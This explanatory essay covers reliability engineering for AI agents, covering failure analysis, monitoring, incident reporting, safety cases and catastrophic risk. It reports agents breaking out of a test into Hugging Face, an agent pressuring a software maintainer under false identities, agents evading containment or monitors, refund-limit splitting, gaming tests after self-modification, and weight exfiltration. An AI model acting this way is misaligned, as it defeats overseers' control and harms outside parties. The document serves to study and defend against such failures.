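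A defendant can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen how the harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Britain's highest court at the time held the defendant liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from the lamps, even though nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion.

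The result depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned another worker. The employer was not liable. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although both would have caused burns.

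The same argument could arise over AI agents. If the foreseeable harm is that an agent in a hacking test gets into a computer outside the test, OpenAI's records from May to July make it hard to call the breach of Hugging Face unforeseeable. It wouldn't matter that nobody had predicted 700 agents cooperating through an improvised message board. If a court described the harm as a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, OpenAI would have a better defence. A claimant would also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the loss. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents. Those documents could show how detailed the warnings were and who received them.

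## What should engineers do about AI failures they cannot foresee one by one?

An airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds can expect some wrong payments without knowing which customers will get them. Pan and colleagues argue that established reliability engineering still suits such systems if engineers reinterpret some of its terms. In their programme, engineers define failure and the operating conditions, analyse how the system could fail, test it under stress, monitor it in use, fix what goes wrong and retest after every change.

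### Defining and listing the failures of a refund agent

Suppose the airline's agent handles 20,000 requests a month. It reads the customer's message, looks up the booking and the fare rules, and tells the payment system what to pay. The airline first has to decide what counts as a failure. Paying the wrong amount is a failure, and so is paying the right amount after opening another customer's file, but passing an unclear case to staff is not. The operating conditions might be requests in English, about the airline's own tickets, for up to $2,000.

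The airline also has to decide what counts as part of the system, which is harder than it would be for a pump. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single part appears to have failed. A refund agent could make the same mistake with last year's fare rules, so the airline should count the search tool, the payment system and the supervising staff as parts of the system.

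Engineers next do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a system could fail and look for causes, warning signs and controls. Part of the list for the refund agent might look like this.

| Failure | Possible cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is too large | An outdated fare rule | The refund exceeds the amount paid | The payment system compares the two |
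| The customer gets two refunds | The payment system answers slowly and the agent tries again | Two payments for one booking | The payment system accepts each request number only once |
| A stranger gets the money | A planted instruction in an email | A new bank account | Refunds go only to the original card |
| The agent refuses a valid claim | A misread medical certificate | A complaint, if the customer makes one | Staff recheck a sample of refusals |

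A traditional FMEA often examines a machine one part at a time, but some of these failures come from how the parts interact. When a customer gets two refunds, the payment system may have paid correctly and the agent may have sensibly retried a request that seemed to have failed. Pan and colleagues therefore ask engineers to consider four levels: the technical components, the loop in which the agent plans and checks its actions, whether the agent stays within its authority, and the network of agents and people around it.

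No list of failure causes will be complete, but a payment system that blocks refunds larger than the customer's original payment does so even when the cause is one nobody listed. Wrongly refused claims have no equivalent control and don't appear in the payment records. An airline that counted only bad payments could therefore reduce its measured failure rate by refusing more people.

Pan and colleagues decide which failures to tackle first by multiplying the probability of each kind of violation by its average severity. If the airline has 40 double payments a month at $300 each and two payments to strangers at $900 each, the double payments cost $12,000 and the payments to strangers cost $1,800, so the double payments should come first on this measure. But Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the airline should also consider how bad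 the worst case could be.

### Testing under stress

Hardware engineers often test parts at high temperatures to make them age faster, then use a known relationship between heat and ageing to estimate how long the parts will last in normal use. For AI, Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up failure: run more tasks, supply harder inputs or worsen the operating conditions. The airline could run a year's worth of requests in a few days, add contradictory and malicious messages, and make the payment system slow or unavailable. Tan and colleagues, whom Pan and colleagues cite, introduced faults into an agent's network traffic and found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model.

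The classical method needs changing here, because no general formula converts an agent's failures under stress into a failure rate in normal use, though sometimes a simple calculation is enough. If the agent pays twice in 20% of tests with a slow payment system, and the payment system is that slow for one real request in 500, about 0.04% of requests will lead to a double payment, or eight a month. The airline can't estimate the rate this way for planted instructions, because attackers choose how often to send them.

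Pan and colleagues therefore use stress tests mainly to see how performance declines and whether the airline could detect, contain and undo the damage. They summarise a laboratory study in which researchers attacked an image classifier at several strengths while retraining it. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, which a single test score would not have shown.

### Monitoring, repairing and testing again

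Once the agent is in use, Pan and colleagues want every payment instruction to go through a checkpoint that the agent can't alter or switch off. Fixed rules can block forbidden payments. A separate monitor can look for suspicious patterns of steps that each seem ordinary, such as 20 small refunds to one card. The response should match the danger, starting with more detailed logging and rising to pausing the agent, requiring human approval, blocking the payment or isolating the agent completely. The airline can then measure how many serious failures the monitor misses, how many false alarms it raises and how quickly staff contain a problem.

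Engineers call the next stage a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff record each failure, find the cause, fix it and check whether the failure rate has fallen. Suppose the agent made 40 wrong refunds in the month before a fix and 24 in the month after, with 20,000 requests each month. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(40 + 24) = 8. The drop of 16 is twice that, which is reasonable evidence of improvement. If failures come in clusters and the variance is three times as large, as it was for Pony AI's disengagements, the standard deviation is about 14 and the drop could easily be chance.

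Retraining a model or rewriting its prompt may affect how it handles unrelated requests, so an engineer can't assume that everything else still works as before, as a mechanic who replaces a worn pump usually can. After each change, the airline would need about 3,000 trials without a wrong refund to show again that the rate of wrong refunds is below 1 in 1,000. With weekly changes, that comes to about 156,000 trials a year. If another company supplies the model and updates it without notice, the airline may not know that its evidence is out of date, so its contract should require a warning.

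Pan and colleagues would treat a system's changes to itself the same way. They would give each change a version number and an independent test, compare failures before and after it, and have a human approve the important changes. They warn that a higher test score after such a change may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test.

Nobody has yet measured how much this programme reduces failures in real use. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of agent reliability are preprints based on simulated tasks or on faults the researchers invented. They describe their controls on agents' information, memory and actions as sound practice whose effect in the field is unknown. They therefore advise starting with tasks where a human confirms the result, and requiring approval for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in use. For the airline, this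 would mean having staff approve refunds at first, even though that removes much of the saving.

### Preventing failures or undoing them

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including America's CISA (2026), published guidance on adopting AI agents. A newsletter by TinyFish quotes their advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Making failures reversible can save more than preventing them. Suppose the airline's agent makes 100 wrong refunds a month, which cost $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. Preventing half of them would reduce the cost to $50,000. If the airline instead made 90 of them reversible, at $20 per reversal, the cost would be 90 × $20 + 10 × $1,000 = $11,800. Prevention alone would have to stop about 88 of the 100 failures to match that.

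The airline could make refunds reversible by holding each payment for a day. It wouldn't need to know in advance which payments would be wrong or why, but it would have to notice the wrong ones within the day. Each failure it catches saves $980, so it must catch at least 52 of the 100 to do better than halving the failures. The delay would also affect all 20,000 customers, not just the 100 with wrong refunds. If it cost the airline $2 per customer in complaints and lost business, that would add $40,000 and bring the total to $51,800. Halving the failures would then be slightly cheaper, provided that prevention cost little.

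The airline can both prevent failures and make them reversible. If it prevented half of them and made nine-tenths of the rest reversible, the 50 that still happened would cost $5,900. It could also reduce the cost of waiting by holding only refunds above $500 or those going to a new account.

Fast detection helps even when the airline can't reverse a payment, because staff can stop the next one. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and recommends better detection to limit the damage. It also warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may shut down far more than necessary. Without a record of which version of the agent handled each refund, for example, the airline may have to stop all refunds instead of suspending one version.

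### When two checks miss the same error

The airline could also add a second check before each payment. If each check misses 1% of wrong refunds, and the misses are independent, only one wrong refund in 10,000 gets past both.

But the checks may share a weakness, which makes a common-cause failure possible. Suppose 30% of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a blurred scan. These shared misses make up 0.3% of wrong refunds. Both checks miss another 0.7% × 0.7% ≈ 0.005% by coincidence, for a total of about 0.305%. That is about 30 in every 10,000 wrong refunds, compared with one if the checks failed independently. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because it would miss the same 30.

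Experimental evidence for this problem goes back to *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two of them failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Different students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

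Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend.

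Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models, because they make few real errors. Even so, the airline shouldn't assume that a model from a second company gives it an independent check.

Engineers could instead test whether the two checks fail independently by putting 10,000 deliberately wrong refunds through both. If each check misses about 100, we would expect about one shared miss if they fail independently, and about 30 if they fail together as often as in the example above. Butler and Finelli's objection to such experiments applied to software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, whereas checks that miss 1% of errors can be compared with far fewer tests. The result will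 be misleading if the invented errors differ from real ones.

A second check usually works best when it uses different information from the first. Pan and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi implying that a chain of agents does no better than one ideal decision-maker with the same information, unless some agent brings in new information. Two models that read the same blurred medical certificate may both misread it, but a phone call to the clinic would settle what it says. Similarly, software can check the refund amount against the payment system's record of what the customer paid.

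Parts can also fail together because an error in one causes errors in others. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system in which researchers introduced errors into object detection and into the car's estimate of its own position. A statistical model that let an error in one part trigger errors in others described the results better than models that treated the parts as independent. Errors could spread in a similar way if the refund agent passed a summary such as "approved" to a payment agent. In recent experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authority in some set-ups, even as the agents completed more tasks. Pan and colleagues advise checking each important action against the original authorisation, which here would be the customer's request and the airline's rules.

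### Reporting incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for these systems. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

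According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Suppose the refund agent gets around its $2,000 limit by splitting a customer's $3,000 refund into two payments of $1,500. That would resemble a control incident if it was serious enough. If the payment system blocked the second payment, it would be closer to a near miss. But if the agent split the refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's email, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would fall outside the definition.

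Most of the agencies' advice doesn't depend on predicting what an agent will do. They tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their containment. Developers should give agents access only to what the task needs, and plant "canaries", decoys that no legitimate task would touch, to reveal agents that have strayed. After an incident, developers should automatically stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and keep the evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should plan for a monitor that breaks down or is tampered with.

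Before restarting, developers should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. National Law Review also describes "training-safe recovery", which means responding to an incident without teaching the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to see. A model penalised only when a monitor caught it, for instance, might learn to avoid the monitor.

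Near misses are valuable because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* discusses July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% isn't a failure rate for ordinary AI products.

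The article proposes a short standard record of each incident so that organisations can compare incidents. The record would state the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, how people detected and contained those actions, who was affected, and on what conditions work resumed. It would separate what the agent did from guesses about its intentions. It would also need the number of runs or tasks so that engineers could estimate incident rates.

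Engineers have to set up record-keeping before a failure occurs. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Therac-25's manufacturer also had trouble reproducing the first accident in Tyler, and an operator's memory of what she had typed helped to solve the problem. An airline can't rely on its AI agent's recollection in the same way, so it needs logs that the agent can't change.

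TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for neglecting outsiders. He writes that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and that about half reached somebody outside the company. His own tally suggests the true number is probably over 80. Mitiga could profit from such worries, but the delays he lists are serious. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. The agencies recommend notifying affected parties, but little can be undone after 84 days, so outsiders need their own records of what agents do on their systems.

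Although the practices are voluntary, they will probably become a benchmark for judging whether developers acted reasonably, according to National Law Review, and that is what a court would have to decide in a negligence case. The practices could also discourage companies from reporting near misses, since a report would be evidence that the company knew about a danger. NIST is also working on broader guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it may divide its incident guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

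### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, a reliability case, before giving an AI system more independence. For the refund agent, the claim might be that it makes fewer than one wrong refund per 1,000 English-language requests for up to $2,000. The document would describe the tests and monitoring that support this claim, and list the changes to the model, fare rules or payment software that would make the evidence outdated.

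Developers can use the same approach during training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. The October practices set a looser condition, that developers should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. A required safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Boisjoly wanted before the Challenger launch.

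Training makes such a case hard to write because the model keeps changing. An argument that relies on the model's good behavior in last week's tests may be out of date before anyone reviews it. An argument based on isolation should last longer, since a blocked network connection stays blocked whatever the model has learned. But a more capable model may find a way around it, so engineers should also state which new abilities or events would lead them to stop the run.

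The people who write a safety case usually also want it to succeed. The Therac-25 manufacturer's safety analysis assigned a tiny probability to a dangerous error and left out programming mistakes. An independent reviewer might have asked about the omission. The October practices recommend outside auditors and evaluators for this work, but Irregular was an outside evaluator, and its own set-up was at fault. A reviewer should therefore test at least some of the claims instead of only reading them.

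### When agents do the repairs

Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that AI agents should respond first when a company's software breaks and call a human only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to do this and the agents to fix many problems. He worries about a complicated incident in which the agents try to help but make things worse. People would then have to understand both the original problem and how the agents had changed it, perhaps while the agents were still changing it.

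For example, suppose the airline's payment system slows down and refund requests pile up. An operations agent starts more copies of the refund agent to clear the backlog. The extra requests slow the payment system further, and each copy retries its payments. By the time a human looks, the airline has issued thousands of double refunds, and the operations agent is still adding copies.

Hochstein compares the danger to the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, in which complex automatic controls behaved in ways that pilots did not expect. He also doubts that better models will be easier to understand, because people can predict their colleagues fairly well but have little experience with minds that work differently. He does not estimate how often agents will cause incidents, so his warning could be right even if they prevented many more than they caused. In that case, a company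 might still benefit from using them.

Tane expects an agent to call a human when it meets something new. This depends on the agent recognising when it can't handle a problem, and agents' confidence in their own work is a weak guide to whether they can. Setting the limit outside the agent is more reliable. Ordinary software could allow the agent two attempts at a repair, then freeze it and call someone. The airline could also restrict it to changes that staff can reverse, such as restarting a program.

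*Taming the Unpredictable* (Brush, 2026), a talk by a Google engineering director, recommends "generic mitigations" for systems too complex to understand fully. These help whatever the cause of a failure, such as returning to yesterday's version of the software. The airline might stop all refunds for an hour. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agents may cause damage faster than people can respond, so mitigations must sometimes be automatic. They also pointed out that shutting down one computer may not be enough when an agent can act through several connected services. The airline should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions everywhere at once.

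These limits answer much of Hochstein's objection for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour. They work less well where stopping is dangerous. If an agent is balancing supply and demand on a power grid, stopping the agent could cause a blackout, so the operator would need a simpler control system ready to take over.

### When one failure could be final

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accept that people can learn from the failures of today's specialised AI, which they consider about as serious as cybersecurity failures. But they argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, could kill everyone. Nobody would be left to learn from the failure or try again, so even a realistic test could happen only once.

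A much smaller example shows why the objection is sound in principle. Suppose the airline's 100 failures still cost $100,000 in total, but one costs $90,100 and the other 99 cost $100 each. If the airline makes 90 of the small failures reversible, so that each costs $20 instead of $100, the total falls to $92,800. That is only about 7% less, even though the airline has dealt with 90% of its failures. Recovery is a good strategy only if it covers the failures that cause most of the harm.

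For advanced agents, one such failure could be a model copying itself out of its developer's control. National Law Review reports that the October practices focus particularly on ways of copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of running a model where nobody monitors it. A developer can shut down agents on its own computers but may be unable to stop a copy on somebody else's, so it has to prevent this failure by keeping the weights out of the agents' reach and stopping the run if that protection breaks.

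One reply to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker is that failures of highly capable agents have so far varied in severity. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and into Hugging Face, but people stopped them, studied what happened and changed the controls. The British tests also gave a warning without causing known harm. These cases are evidence against the claim that control of an AI system either works completely or fails completely, at least for current systems. They are weaker evidence about a system that could hide its early failures or prevent people from shutting it down.

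Another reply is that their standard gives engineers no target they can reach, because they want no failures at all but also say this is impossible. They suggest relying on specialised AI, which they think could provide most of the benefits, although they doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on more general systems. This is a reason to limit which systems people build, as Perrow argued about technologies prone to normal accidents, and better incident reports can't replace such limits.

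Developers who build such systems anyway would have to limit both the size of each risk and how often they take it. If a safeguard against an irreversible failure has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each training run, it has about a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.
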